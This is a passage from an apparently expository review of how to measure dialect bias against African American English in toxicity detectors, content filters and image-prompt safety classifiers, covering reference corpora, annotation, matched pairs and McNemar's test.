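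Besse and colleagues also propose a test that takes the pessimist's approach described earlier, presuming disparate impact until the data show that the ratio is above a chosen limit. The German credit data would fail this test at a limit of 0.8.

### Which measures are stable in small samples

Jourdan, Loubes and colleagues (2023), in *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?*, directly tested how much different measures vary. They trained models to predict which of 28 occupations a person had from a short biography, using a dataset of about 400,000 people. They drew 50 samples each of 10,000, 20,000, 50,000 and 120,000 biographies, then trained one model on 70% of each sample and tested it on the rest, for a total of 200 models. Because each model had its own sample, the spread of the results includes variation from different test cases, which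 running ten seeds on one test set leaves out.

For each occupation, they calculated three gaps between women and men: how often the model predicts the occupation (group parity), how often it correctly identifies people who have it (the true positive rate), and how often its predictions of it are correct (predictive parity). Each gap is a difference, not a ratio. Of the three measures, the true positive rate is the most similar to the FPR, since both cover only cases with a particular label.

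All three gaps were unstable in the smaller samples. For surgeons, the gap in true positive rates favoured men in most samples, but it favoured women in some samples of 10,000 or 20,000. Group parity varied least. For surgeons, Jourdan and colleagues report a spread of about 0.01 for group parity, 0.1 for the true positive rate and 0.2 for predictive parity. They recommend group parity for small datasets.

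The reason is the same as with the tweets. A sample of 10,000 contains 51 female surgeons, about 15 of whom end up in the test set. The true positive rate for women is calculated from only those 15, while group parity uses every woman in the test set.

But the comparison makes group parity look more stable than it is. At the smallest sample size, the models predicted "surgeon" for about 41 of 3,000 test biographies, or 1.4%. A gap between two shares of that size is always small in absolute terms, and so is its spread, but a spread of 0.01 is large relative to a share of 0.014. A ratio of the two shares would have varied much more, as the favourable ratio does on DWMW17.

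Jourdan and colleagues also found that the choice of measure can reverse the apparent effect of a remedy. They removed signs of gender from the biographies by giving everyone the same pronouns and the first name Camille. The models then predicted "surgeon" and "physician" for more women. The change favoured women when measured by group parity and the true positive rate, but it favoured men when measured by predictive parity, because the additional predictions for women were less often correct. They advise using the main measures together and training enough models to see how much each measure varies.

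## Comparing flag rates on posts without toxicity labels

A detector can flag posts in African American English (AAE) more often than posts in Standard American English (SAE) without being biased. The AAE posts may be toxic more often, or the people who collected them may have searched for words that bring in toxic AAE posts. An auditor can't rule out either explanation on a dataset like DWMW17, which began with a keyword search.

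Auditors usually address this by running the detector on a reference corpus, a collection of posts that nobody gathered or labelled for toxicity. They know only each post's estimated dialect or its author's race, and they compare how often the detector flags each group. A keyword search for toxic posts can't explain a gap between the groups, because none was used to collect the corpus. Without toxicity labels, the detector also can't be scored as correct for repeating mistakes it learned from its annotators.

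### The assumption that takes the place of labels

The comparison assumes that the average post is equally likely to be toxic in either dialect. Sap and colleagues state this assumption in a footnote and add that testing it would require a deep understanding of social norms about profanity. Zhou, Sap and colleagues make the same assumption about writers of different races in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*.

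If the assumption holds, and b is the share of posts that are toxic in both dialects, then:

gap in flag rates = (1 − b) × gap in FPR − b × gap in FNR

On ordinary Twitter, b is small. Founta and colleagues estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the kind of abuse. The gap in flag rates is therefore almost the same as the gap in actual false positive rates (FPRs), a gap that biased labels can hide.

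The assumption that hate speech is equally common in both dialects could be wrong in either direction. Davidson and colleagues expected white-aligned tweets to contain more racism and hate speech, because white people often direct both at African Americans. If they are right, even a detector that flags the two dialects equally often for hate speech is biased against AAE.

### Five detectors and 15.6 million tweets

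In 2019, Davidson and colleagues trained a logistic regression detector on each of five Twitter datasets: DWMW17, FDCL18, a harassment dataset by Golbeck and others, and two datasets labelled for racism and sexism, one by Waseem and Hovy and one by Waseem alone. They took reference tweets from the corpus of Blodgett and colleagues, keeping only users whose tweets averaged at least an 80% probability of being in one dialect. This left 1.1 million "black-aligned" tweets, used to represent AAE, and 14.5 million "white-aligned" ones. They drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tweets from each group and averaged the share of tweets that each detector assigned to each class.

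The table gives the main results. The last two columns come from a second test, which compares only tweets containing the same word.

| Training data and label | AAE | SAE | Ratio | Ratio, tweets with the n-word | Ratio, tweets with "bitch" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DWMW17, offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.65 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| DWMW17, hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.57 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| FDCL18, abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.24 | 1.30 | 0.96 |
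| FDCL18, hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.81 | 0.98 | 2.73 |
| Waseem, sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 1.99 | 1.55 | 1.20 |
| Waseem and Hovy, sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.02 |
| Golbeck, harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.40 | 1.10 | 1.09 |

Including the labels not shown here, detectors flagged AAE tweets more often than SAE tweets in nine of the eleven comparisons. The only clear exception was racism, a label the Waseem and Hovy detector assigned to 0.1% of AAE tweets and 0.3% of SAE tweets. The FDCL18 detector classed AAE tweets as spam 1.85 times as often as SAE tweets.

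With this many tweets, chance is not a serious explanation. Real differences in toxicity might be, so it is worth calculating how large they would have to be. The FDCL18 detector classed 28.9% of AAE tweets and 14.1% of SAE tweets as abusive or hateful. Suppose that every flag on an SAE tweet was wrong, so that the FPR for SAE was about 14.1%. For AAE to have the same FPR, at least 17% of the AAE tweets would have to be toxic, and the detector would have to catch every one:

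(28.9 − 14.1) / (100 − 14.1) = 17.2%

That is several times the 3% that Founta and colleagues estimate for Twitter as a whole. The detector would therefore still flag harmless AAE tweets more often even if the equal-toxicity assumption were fairly inaccurate. The argument is weaker if all swearing counts as toxic, because the toxic share could then be much higher than 3%.

### Tweets that contain the same word

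Some of the gap could come from vocabulary, since the detectors associate certain words with abuse and AAE speakers use some of those words more often. Davidson and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on tweets containing the n-word spelled with a final "a", and again on tweets containing "bitch". Most of the gaps shrank and several reversed.

But this test can show little difference in flag rates between dialects, because the detectors trained on DWMW17 and FDCL18 put more than 99% of the tweets with either word into one of their toxic classes, in both dialects. Even the largest ratio in the last two columns, 2.73, reflects a different choice of toxic class rather than more flags. The FDCL18 detector called 7.4% of the AAE tweets with "bitch" hateful, against 2.7% of the SAE ones, but it called correspondingly fewer of the AAE tweets abusive.

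A detector can also treat a word the same way in both dialects and still flag one dialect far more often. A filter that blocked every tweet containing the n-word would have a ratio of 1 in this test, yet it would block 15 times as large a share of AAE tweets as of SAE tweets. Davidson and colleagues point out that African Americans typically use this spelling innocuously, and they expected detectors to flag it more often in white-aligned tweets. This was clear only for the two hate labels, and for FDCL18 the difference was slight (91.2% against 93.0%).

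The two words also account for only about 2 percentage points of the original 10.8-point gap. This estimate comes from multiplying each word's frequency by the share of tweets containing it that the DWMW17 detector classified as offensive. The rest of the gap comes from tweets with neither word. Davidson and colleagues suspect that other keywords and more innocuous features of the dialect both contribute, but they did not examine what the detectors had learned.

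The ratios for rare classes in this second test may be inaccurate. Some class shares add up to about 101%, and many of the smallest are almost exactly 1%, or one tweet in a sample of 100. Both would happen if the averages left out samples with no tweet in the class. In that case, the 1.15 ratio for hate speech should be about 1.3. The significance tests don't make these ratios more reliable, because they treat the random samples as independent observations. Even a difference between 98.8% and 99.1% gets the highest significance mark.

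### Grouping authors by self-reported race

Sap and colleagues ran their two detectors on a sample of tweets from the same Blodgett corpus, all with a dialect probability above 80%. They also ran the detectors on a second corpus, grouped by users' self-reported race. Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar had built that corpus by asking 4,132 survey participants for their race and Twitter handle, then collecting 5.4 million of their tweets. Of the participants, 3,184 were white and 374 were African American.

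| Detector and label | AAE | White-aligned English | Ratio | African American authors | White authors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DWMW17, offensive | 38.7% | 18.5% | 2.1 | 20.0% | 13.5% | 1.5 |
| FDCL18, abusive | 24.6% | 11.4% | 2.2 | 10.8% | 7.4% | 1.5 |

These are average probabilities, not shares of flagged tweets. A detector that gave every AAE tweet a 39% probability of being offensive and every SAE tweet 19% would flag none of them at a threshold of 50%. But others, including Sabadin and colleagues, quote the result as a flag rate, writing that classifiers label AAE offensive up to twice as often. Davidson and colleagues' counts show gaps of similar size, so the claim is probably about right for detectors of that generation.

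The smaller gap by race is expected, since dialect is only a loose proxy for race. It is also valuable evidence, because the groups were formed without the dialect estimator.

In the same study, the FPRs showed a larger disparity than the flag rates on the reference corpora. The FPR for "offensive" was about five times as high for AAE as for white-aligned English, and the FPR for "abusive" was almost six times as high. An FPR can therefore overstate as well as understate the disparity that speakers encounter in everyday use. The two measures cover different tweets, and those in DWMW17 came from a keyword search.

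Perspective shows a similar contrast. Its toxicity score had a correlation of 0.31 with AAE in DWMW17 and 0.45 in FDCL18, but only 0.06 in the Blodgett corpus and 0.04 with being African American in the survey corpus. A detector can flag AAE tweets twice as often as other tweets and still produce a similarly small correlation. For example, if a tenth of tweets are in AAE and the detector flags 10% of those and 5% of the rest, the correlation is only about 0.07.

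In 2019, Sap and colleagues reported both FPRs and flag rates on posts without toxicity labels. Davidson and colleagues had also compared the dialects without using an FPR. Halevy and colleagues therefore overstated their case when they wrote in 2021 that earlier work had measured dialect bias by the FPR alone.

### When the FPR and the ratio disagree

Zhou and colleagues applied both measures to several attempts to reduce bias, and the measures did not always agree. They trained RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT, on the non-spam tweets in FDCL18. They measured the FPR on AAE tweets in the FDCL18 test set and compared flag rates by race on 12,000 random tweets from the survey corpus.

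One of Zhou and colleagues' methods, DataMaps-Hard, filters the training data. It tracks a model's confidence in each tweet's label during training and keeps a third of the data, drawn from the tweets that are hard for the model to classify. The idea is that detectors learn shortcuts from easy tweets, such as treating every swear word as abuse. For comparison, they also trained a model on a random third of the data.

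| Training data | FPR, AAE | Flagged, African American authors | Flagged, white authors | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets | 16.84% | 12.61% | 7.24% | 5.37 | 1.74 |
| Random third | 16.67% | 13.24% | 8.28% | 4.96 | 1.60 |
| DataMaps-Hard | 13.71% | 11.67% | 6.36% | 5.31 | 1.84 |
| Relabelled tweets | 12.69% | 10.60% | 6.93% | 3.67 | 1.53 |

With DataMaps-Hard, the FPR for AAE fell by about three percentage points, but the ratio of African American to white authors' flag rates rose from 1.74 to 1.84. Both groups were flagged less often, and the rate fell proportionally more for white authors. The gap between the two rates hardly changed in percentage points.

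These results don't show that the FPR hid a growing bias, because the first column is a rate for one dialect and the last is a ratio between two groups. Zhou and colleagues don't report the FPR for SAE, which may have fallen by just as much. The rates for the comparable groups both fell, for wrongful flags on AAE tweets in one dataset and for flags on tweets by African American authors in the other. The two tests also use different tweets and form the groups differently.

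The rise in the ratio may also be noise. If African American participants wrote tweets in proportion to their number, they wrote about 1,100 of the 12,000. Six or seven fewer flags on those tweets would have kept the ratio at 1.74. Training on a random third of the data, which does not target bias, lowered the ratio by more than DataMaps-Hard raised it.

The example does support the narrower point that a falling FPR in one dialect doesn't show that the gap between groups has closed. An auditor therefore needs the rates for both groups.

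Relabelling the training data worked better. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-3, a language model, to rewrite tweets that were labelled toxic and probably in AAE into white-aligned English, given four example translations. If a detector classified the rewritten version as harmless, they changed the original's label to non-toxic. One such tweet, a complaint about bad texters, ends "don't be mad if I forget about yo ass", which GPT-3 changed to "forget about you". The procedure changed 954 of 8,260 labels, or 12%.

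The detector trained on the new labels had the lowest FPR for AAE, the smallest gap by race and the lowest ratio. Its F1 score fell from 92.3 to 91.6, though part of that drop may be because it no longer repeats annotators' mistakes.

Changing the labels of random AAE tweets from toxic to non-toxic would also teach a detector to flag AAE less, so some improvement was to be expected whatever the quality of the new labels. Three of the researchers provided better evidence by reading 50 of the changed tweets, and on average they agreed with 84% of the changes. At that rate, about 150 of the 954 changes would be wrong, and the researchers were judging their own method. They warn against using the method in practice, partly because GPT-3 has probably seen few varieties of AAE.

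Another FPR in the study is also based on very few tweets labelled non-toxic. Zhou and colleagues measured the FPR on 553 test tweets containing identity terms that can be slurs, including reclaimed ones. The unmodified detector's rate was 85.71% in every run, and the rates of all the models are consistent with only 14 of the 553 tweets being labelled non-toxic.

### When the same words decide the flag and the dialect

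In a reference corpus grouped by estimated dialect, the grouping itself can raise the AAE group's flag rate. Blodgett and colleagues' estimator relies on word frequencies, as the detectors largely do, so tweets containing a word that raises both the AAE probability and the toxicity score will collect in the AAE group and be flagged more often.

An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Take 1,000 AAE tweets and 1,000 SAE tweets, and let 100 in each group contain a word that the detector always flags. It flags nothing else, so the true ratio is 1. Now suppose that the estimator recognises all the AAE tweets with the word but only 60% of those without it, and also mistakes 20 of the 100 SAE tweets with the word for AAE:

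| Estimated dialect | Tweets | Flagged | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAE | 660 | 120 | 18.2% |
| SAE | 1,340 | 80 | 6.0% |

The ratio is now 3, although the detector treats the dialects identically. Errors unrelated to toxicity instead mix the groups and pull the ratio towards 1.

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the estimator may have amplified their gaps in this way. They selected users by the average of all their tweets, so one word in one tweet has little influence on which group that tweet falls into. This makes the risk lower than in studies that classify each tweet separately.

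Sap and colleagues looked for such shared words in the toxicity datasets. In FDCL18, the words that most strongly predicted the "hateful" label were two forms of the n-word that the estimator also associates strongly with AAE. Removing the tweets that contained them lowered the correlation between AAE and "hateful" from 0.14 to 0.05, but slightly raised the correlation between AAE and "abusive", from 0.36 to 0.38. Almost all the other correlations remained after any single word was removed. One word is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but many words together still could.

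Using self-reported race avoids the problem, and the ratios are still 1.5 in the study by Sap and colleagues and 1.74 for Zhou and colleagues' unmodified detector. Shared words in the estimator therefore can't be the only cause of the gap. But both results come from the same 374 African American participants, and people who answer a survey about their Twitter account may not be typical users.

The choice of cut-off also changes which tweets count as AAE. When Zhou and colleagues assign each tweet its most probable dialect, their FDCL18 training data contain 8,260 toxic AAE tweets. Halevy and colleagues use a 60% cut-off, which leaves only 1,265 AAE tweets, toxic or not, in the whole dataset. An AAE flag rate from one study may therefore describe a much broader group than one from another, so an auditor should repeat the comparison at several cut-offs.

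### Newer comparisons of scores

Later studies have compared toxicity scores from more tools without using labels. In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) tested Perspective, two versions of Detoxify and three tools that measure positive or negative sentiment. They counted expressions from a dictionary of African American speech with more than 1,800 entries, rather than relying only on estimated dialect. They applied the tools to 500 tweets, 634 film reviews on YouTube, and two collections of interviews, one with African American speakers and one with white speakers from Ohio.

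On Twitter, the highest-scoring fifth of texts with no AAE expressions had Perspective scores of at least 0.25, while the top fifth of texts with at least one started at about 0.55. Swearing could explain part of this difference, so Resende and colleagues fitted a regression that also included counts of swear words, other types of vocabulary and parts of speech. With these included, more AAE expressions still predicted higher Perspective scores in the tweets, reviews and interviews. On Twitter, the coefficient for AAE expressions was about a quarter of the one for swear words. For the version of Detoxify that its developers call "unbiased", the effect of AAE expressions was not significant on Twitter but was significant in the reviews and interviews.

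The dictionary count is a doubtful measure of dialect in the interviews, because white speakers from Ohio used more "AAE expressions" per interview (480) than African American speakers did (434). Many entries must be words that other Americans also use, so a higher score for those words doesn't clearly show bias against AAE. The Twitter result is more convincing, since AAE tweets contained 43% more of the expressions.

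Ghimire (2025) compared average scores from toxic-bert, an open-source detector, on 10,000 tweets in each dialect. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for AAE and 0.148 for SAE, a ratio of about 1.9. The average "identity hate" score was almost nine times as high for AAE, at 0.046 compared with 0.005 for SAE. This second ratio is larger mainly because its denominator is small, and neither identity hate average implies that many tweets were flagged.

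Averages also don't show how scores are distributed. The median AAE tweet scored about 0.05 for toxicity, so a minority of high-scoring tweets produces most of the difference. How often authors are flagged depends on the share of tweets that score above the platform's threshold. Ghimire plots this share and finds it higher for AAE at every threshold except the extremes. Ghimire selected each tweet individually using the 80% cut-off, so words that affect both the dialect estimate and the toxicity score could account for some of the gap.

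### Filters on training data for language models

The same comparison works for filters that select web pages for training language models. These filters remove flagged pages from the training data rather than from a platform.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a large collection of web text whose creators had removed every document containing a word from a blocklist. The list was originally compiled to keep bad words out of a search engine's suggestions. It removed 42% of the documents whose most probable dialect was AAE and 6.2% of the white-aligned ones, a ratio of almost 7. Much of the removed text was not obscene. When Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 removed documents by topic, only 31% fell into largely sexual groups, while other groups dealt with medicine, law or politics.

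Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, tested 16 newer filters that use models to assess a text's language, toxicity or quality. They compared about 235,000 web texts that the estimator rated at least 80% likely to be AAE with an equal number of white-aligned texts. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the AAE texts lower scores on average, which makes those texts more likely to be removed.

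The paper's own checks cast doubt on whether those texts are AAE. Three native speakers with training in linguistics read a sample of C4 texts that the estimator had classed as AAE. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts with an estimated AAE probability between 50% and 60%, but in only 23% of those at 90% or more. Many of the others were lists of search terms or names of artists such as Lil Wayne. The estimator was trained on tweets, and on web pages a stricter cut-off selected a smaller share of texts with AAE features.

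A quality filter should reject a list of search terms. If the texts in the filter test resemble those in C4, most of the texts labeled "AAE" may contain no AAE, and the result is then weak evidence of how the filters treat the dialect. Equal toxicity is also harder to assume for web pages than for tweets, because at least 12% of the AAE documents in the filtered C4 share long word sequences with hip hop lyrics. The same doubts apply to the blocklist result, but Deas and colleagues confirm part of it with a check that doesn't depend on how accurately the dialect of single texts is estimated. They searched for 17 grammatical features of AAE, and all of them became less frequent after the blocklist was applied.

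## Obtaining more non-toxic examples in the minority dialect

To make the false positive rate (FPR) informative again, an auditor needs more harmless posts in African American English (AAE). Distinguishing a rate of 20% from 10% takes about 200 of them. The easiest way to collect more is to assume that ordinary AAE posts are harmless. An auditor can also ask people who know the dialect to label posts, or compare two versions of the same harmless message, one in each dialect.

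### Assuming that ordinary posts are harmless

In 2020, Xia and colleagues tested whether a detector that ignores dialect would wrongly flag fewer AAE tweets. The DWMW17 test set contained only 49 non-toxic AAE tweets, so they also drew 20,000 tweets from the AAE corpus of Blodgett and colleagues. They treated all 20,000 as non-toxic because abuse is rare in everyday tweets.

Their detector has three parts. An encoder turns a tweet into numbers, a classifier uses the numbers to predict whether the tweet is toxic, and an "adversary" uses them to predict whether it is in AAE. The encoder and classifier first train without the adversary. After that, training alternates between two steps. The adversary learns to recognise AAE from the encoder's numbers, and then the encoder and classifier change so as to minimise:

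α × (error in predicting toxicity) + (1 − α) × (error of the adversary's guess, measured against 50%)

An adversary that always outputs a probability of 50% has learned nothing about the dialect. Xia and colleagues set α to 0.05, which puts 95% of the weight on hiding the dialect. The encoder still hid only part of it, since the adversary's accuracy fell by 2 to 10 percentage points.

The table shows the FPR on AAE tweets for the "offensive" label of DWMW17 and the "abusive" label of FDCL18.

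| Training data | AAE tweets tested | Ordinary detector | With adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDCL18 | FDCL18 test set | 20.94% | 17.69% |
| FDCL18 | 20,000 assumed harmless | 16.44% | 14.29% |
| DWMW17 | DWMW17 test set | 38.27% | 42.59% |
| DWMW17 | 20,000 assumed harmless | 23.68% | 24.34% |

The method helped when the detector was trained on FDCL18 but failed when it was trained on DWMW17. Xia and colleagues attribute the failure to the test set, where 97% of the AAE tweets are labelled toxic, leaving too few non-toxic ones to show an improvement. That explanation is reasonable for the third row. (Its rates match 62 and 69 flagged tweets out of 162, so the denominator probably includes tweets labelled hate speech as well as the 49 harmless ones.) But the fourth row has plenty of tweets and shows no improvement either. The training data are a likelier cause, because DWMW17 contains hardly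 any AAE tweets that annotators labelled harmless.

Only the larger sample is big enough to show whether the method works, because a smaller one could miss a real effect. With 20,000 tweets, the margin of error on a rate of 16% is half a percentage point, so the drop from 16.44% to 14.29% is not due to chance. However, Xia and colleagues report no rates for Standard American English (SAE), so their results don't show whether the gap between the dialects narrowed.

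### What a few toxic posts do to the rate

Some of the 20,000 tweets must be toxic, and a detector is right to flag them. The measured rate is therefore a flag rate, and the flag-rate formula in the first section gives the difference between it and the true FPR.

Xia and colleagues checked their assumption by searching for 20 random words from Hatebase. About 2% of the AAE tweets contained one, compared with about 20% of the tweets in the toxicity datasets. A tweet can contain one of these words without being toxic, or be toxic without containing any of them, but 2% is within the range that Founta and colleagues estimate for Twitter.

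If 2% of the tweets are toxic, assuming that none are has little effect on these results. If the detector caught every toxic tweet, its measured rate of 16.44% would correspond to a true FPR of 14.7%. The same error matters much more for a detector that rarely flags anything. The next table assumes that 2% of posts are toxic and that the detector catches 90% of them.

| True FPR | Measured rate | Measured rate divided by true FPR |
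|---|---|---|
| 15% | 16.5% | 1.1 |
| 5% | 6.7% | 1.3 |
| 1% | 2.8% | 2.8 |
| 0.2% | 2.0% | 10 |

Comparing dialects doesn't remove the problem. If the true FPRs were 4% for AAE and 1% for SAE, the measured rates would be 5.7% and 2.8%, so a fourfold disparity would look like a twofold one.

Under this assumption, missed abuse also counts as an improvement. A sample of 20,000 tweets with 2% toxic content contains 400 toxic tweets, and the adversary reduced the number of flags by 430. In principle, almost the whole reduction could be abuse that the new detector no longer catches. That is unlikely, because accuracy on the labelled FDCL18 data fell by less than one percentage point, but the 20,000 tweets can't rule it out.

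Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, offer another argument for the assumption. The tweets they downloaded from the same corpus were already years old, so all of them had survived Twitter's own moderation. The drawback for an audit of dialect bias is that any harmless AAE tweets that Twitter wrongly removed are also missing from the sample, and those are the tweets a similar detector would be most likely to flag.

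How many ordinary posts are toxic also depends on what counts as toxic. Dees (2025), in *Language, Identity, and Bias*, a master's thesis, trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on DWMW17 and ran it on the corpus of Blodgett and colleagues. Dees then read 500 tweets from each of the three classes the detector had assigned:

| Detector's class | Judged harmless | Judged offensive | Judged hateful |
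|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 498 | 2 | 0 |
| Offensive | 150 | 348 | 2 |
| Hateful | 170 | 220 | 109 |

One person judged that 70% of the tweets flagged as offensive were in fact offensive, using a broad standard that covered disrespectful or inappropriate words even where the author meant no harm. Anyone who counts swearing as toxic therefore cannot assume that ordinary tweets are harmless, though the assumption is much safer under a policy against threats and abuse.

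These counts can't be turned directly into an FPR. The detector flagged 320 of the 818 tweets that Dees judged harmless, or 39%, but two thirds of the sample consists of flagged tweets because of how Dees drew it. The correct calculation weights each group by its size:

FPR = f(1 − p) / [ f(1 − p) + (1 − f)(1 − q) ]

Here f is the flag rate in the whole corpus, p is the share of flagged posts that are toxic, and q is the share of unflagged posts that are toxic. Dees doesn't report f, but a BERT detector that Harris and colleagues trained on DWMW17 flagged 29.4% of 50,000 tweets from the corpus. If the shares in the table held for that detector, its FPR would be about 11%. Assuming that all the tweets were non-toxic would give 29%.

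Sampling by prediction with this weighting saves a lot of reading. Almost all the unflagged posts are harmless, which readers can confirm with a modest sample, so they can spend most of their time on flagged posts.

### Labels from people who know the dialect

The number of posts that people must read depends on where the posts come from. If 2% to 3% of ordinary AAE tweets are toxic, reading 210 of them will yield about 200 harmless ones. DWMW17 contains only about 100 AAE tweets labelled non-toxic, so the other 100 would have to come from those labelled toxic. Finding them would require reading 1,000 tweets if one in ten is really harmless, or 400 if one in four is. DWMW17 requires more reading but provides harder cases, because every tweet in it contains a term from the Hatebase list.

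Whoever draws the tweets for rereading should choose them at random from all those labelled toxic, or separately from the flagged and unflagged ones with weights. BERT flagged 488 of the 489 AAE test tweets labelled toxic in DWMW17. Suppose that AAE speakers read a random 100 of the 488 and judge ten of them harmless. If a tenth of all 488 are harmless, BERT's FPR is about 85%, as calculated earlier. The Wilson interval for 10 of 100 runs from 5.5% to 17.4%, which puts the FPR between about 77% and 91%. An afternoon of reading would thus replace a rate of 31%, with an interval of 13% to 58%, by one that is far higher and more precise. (The new interval leaves out the small uncertainty from the 13 labelled negatives.)

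Telling crowdworkers which dialect they are reading is cheaper than recruiting speakers of it, and in the priming experiment it led them to judge texts less harshly. But it doesn't teach them what unfamiliar phrases mean or change their attitudes. Sabadin and colleagues note that annotators with more racist beliefs are more likely to rate AAE as toxic.

Recruiting annotators from the community need not be expensive. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) paid each annotator a $45 gift card to answer seven questions about each of 100 posts. At that price, three people could label 1,000 posts for $1,350. Finding annotators took time, and 21 of the 54 people who filled in the first survey finished the task.

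Their dataset has 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed. Six Black annotators, recruited through the organisation Black in AI, labelled the posts containing the n-word. They disagreed a great deal, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Alpha was 0.19 for whether a use was derogatory and 0.05 for what kind of reclaimed use it was, if any. For whether a moderation system should report the post as hate speech, alpha was 0.17 when the annotators imagined a Black author and −0.06 when they imagined an author who was not Black.

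Such scores can exaggerate disagreement, because when nearly everyone gives the same answer to nearly every post, chance agreement is high and the score drops towards zero. This may explain the −0.06, but probably not all the low scores. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), which describes a dataset checked by AAE speakers, uses a different measure to avoid this problem. Chance and colleagues also interviewed seven annotators from the three communities and traced part of the disagreement to the annotators' personal histories with the words.

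Black annotators can disagree about whether a post is toxic, so an auditor can calculate one false positive rate on the posts that a majority of them consider harmless and another on the posts that all of them consider harmless. If both rates are high, the disagreement doesn't affect the conclusion.

The annotators' answers also depended on who they imagined had written the post. Chance and colleagues compared the share of annotators who wanted a post reported with the score Perspective gave it for attacking someone's identity. For the n-word posts, the average difference was 0.14 when annotators imagined a non-Black author and 0.42 when they imagined a Black one, so Perspective's scores were much closer to their judgments of non-Black authors. Perspective scored none of these 100 posts below 0.40.

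In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight newer systems, four of them built for moderation, on the same 300 posts. By majority vote, about 59% of the posts use the slur in a reclaimed way. WildGuard, an open guard model, flagged every one of these, an FPR of 100% on roughly 177 posts. It also flagged almost all the derogatory posts, so it seems to have reacted to the slur alone. WildGuard's developers built it to screen requests to chatbots, not posts like these. On the n-word posts, almost every system agreed with the majority label less often than expected by chance.

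These results are about slurs, so they don't give an FPR for AAE in general. The selection also favours extreme cases, because Chance and colleagues chose posts that Detoxify had scored as either highly toxic or not toxic. In 2022, Harris and colleagues called for a dataset of posts by Black speakers of AAE with reliable hate speech labels. Neither the 100 n-word posts nor the 1,500 tweets that Dees labelled alone fully meet that need, though each set comes close in a different way.

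### Two versions of one message

A matched pair is two versions of one message that have the same meaning but are in different dialects, so they should have the same toxicity label. Annotators can judge the SAE version, which they are less likely to misread, and the auditor can apply their label to the AAE version. Zhou and colleagues' relabelling with GPT-3 uses the same idea, but with a detector instead of annotators. Pairs also remove differences in topic and in how often each group writes toxic posts from the comparison.

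Suppose a detector judges 200 harmless messages in both dialects:

| | AAE version flagged | AAE version not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE version flagged | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| SAE version not flagged | 16 | 164 | 180 |
| Total | 32 | 168 | 200 |

The FPR is 16% for AAE and 10% for SAE. The detector gave both versions the same label in 180 of the pairs, so only the other 20, called discordant pairs, provide evidence about which dialect it treats worse. If dialect made no difference, the detector would be equally likely to flag the AAE or the SAE version in each discordant pair. It wrongly flagged the AAE version in 16 of them and the SAE version in 4.

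McNemar's test asks how often chance would produce a split at least this uneven. With b pairs flagged only in SAE and c flagged only in AAE, it uses:

(c − b)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and the value in the example is 144/20, or 7.2. With fewer than 25 discordant pairs, an exact coin-toss calculation is safer, and here it gives a p-value of 0.012. A test that treated the versions as 400 unrelated posts would give a p-value of about 0.07, which is not significant at that level.

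The gap between the FPRs is (c − b)/n, where n is the number of pairs, and its 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √( b + c − (c − b)²/n ) / n

That makes the gap 6 percentage points, with an interval of about 2 to 10. The same test works for two detectors run on the same posts, as in the comparison by Xia and colleagues, if the researchers publish how many posts each detector flagged that the other did not.

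### Image prompts in five dialects

The largest recent audit of this kind tested filters for image generators, which block a user's description of a picture (a prompt) if it asks for something harmful. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) started with 2,400 harmless SAE prompts based on photo captions and 2,216 toxic ones from an existing benchmark. They had GPT-5.4 translate each prompt into five dialects and tested the differences with McNemar's test.

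One filter, an open-source classifier called NSFW-T, produced the following FPRs on the harmless prompts. The last column comes from a control described below.

| Dialect | FPR | Change from SAE, in points | Change caused by typos, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 15.58% | | |
| AAE | 32.37% | +16.79 | +0.03 |
| Chicano English | 43.75% | +28.17 | −0.12 |
| Colloquial Singaporean English | 21.29% | +5.71 | +0.41 |
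| Indian English | 15.70% | +0.12 | +0.13 |
| Jamaican English | 8.04% | −7.54 | −0.14 |

Kim and colleagues don't report the discordant counts, but the totals limit them. NSFW-T flagged 374 prompts in SAE and 777 in AAE, so the prompts it flagged only in AAE outnumber those it flagged only in SAE by 403. McNemar's statistic is therefore at least 403²/1,151, or about 141, which is its value if NSFW-T never flagged both versions of a prompt.

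A filter might flag AAE simply because the text looks unfamiliar. To test this, Kim and colleagues randomly changed, deleted or swapped letters in the SAE prompts. They added typos until the text was as far from the original as the dialect version was, measured by CLIP, a model that represents texts and images as lists of numbers. They repeated this with five random seeds. The typos hardly changed NSFW-T's FPR, so unfamiliar spelling doesn't explain how it classifies AAE or Chicano English.

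The result was different for a second filter, LatentGuard. Its FPR rose from 3.79% in SAE to 8.08% in AAE, but typos alone raised it by 3.09 percentage points, leaving only 1.2 points explained by the dialect. Without the typo control, an auditor would have reported that the dialect more than doubles LatentGuard's FPR.

OpenAI's moderation endpoint erred in the opposite direction, missing most of the toxic prompts. It caught 30.0% of them in SAE, 26.9% in AAE and 25.4% in Jamaican English. Typos account for about a third of the drop in AAE and over half in Jamaican English. The endpoint's FPR was close to zero in every dialect, so an audit of the FPR alone would not have revealed a problem.

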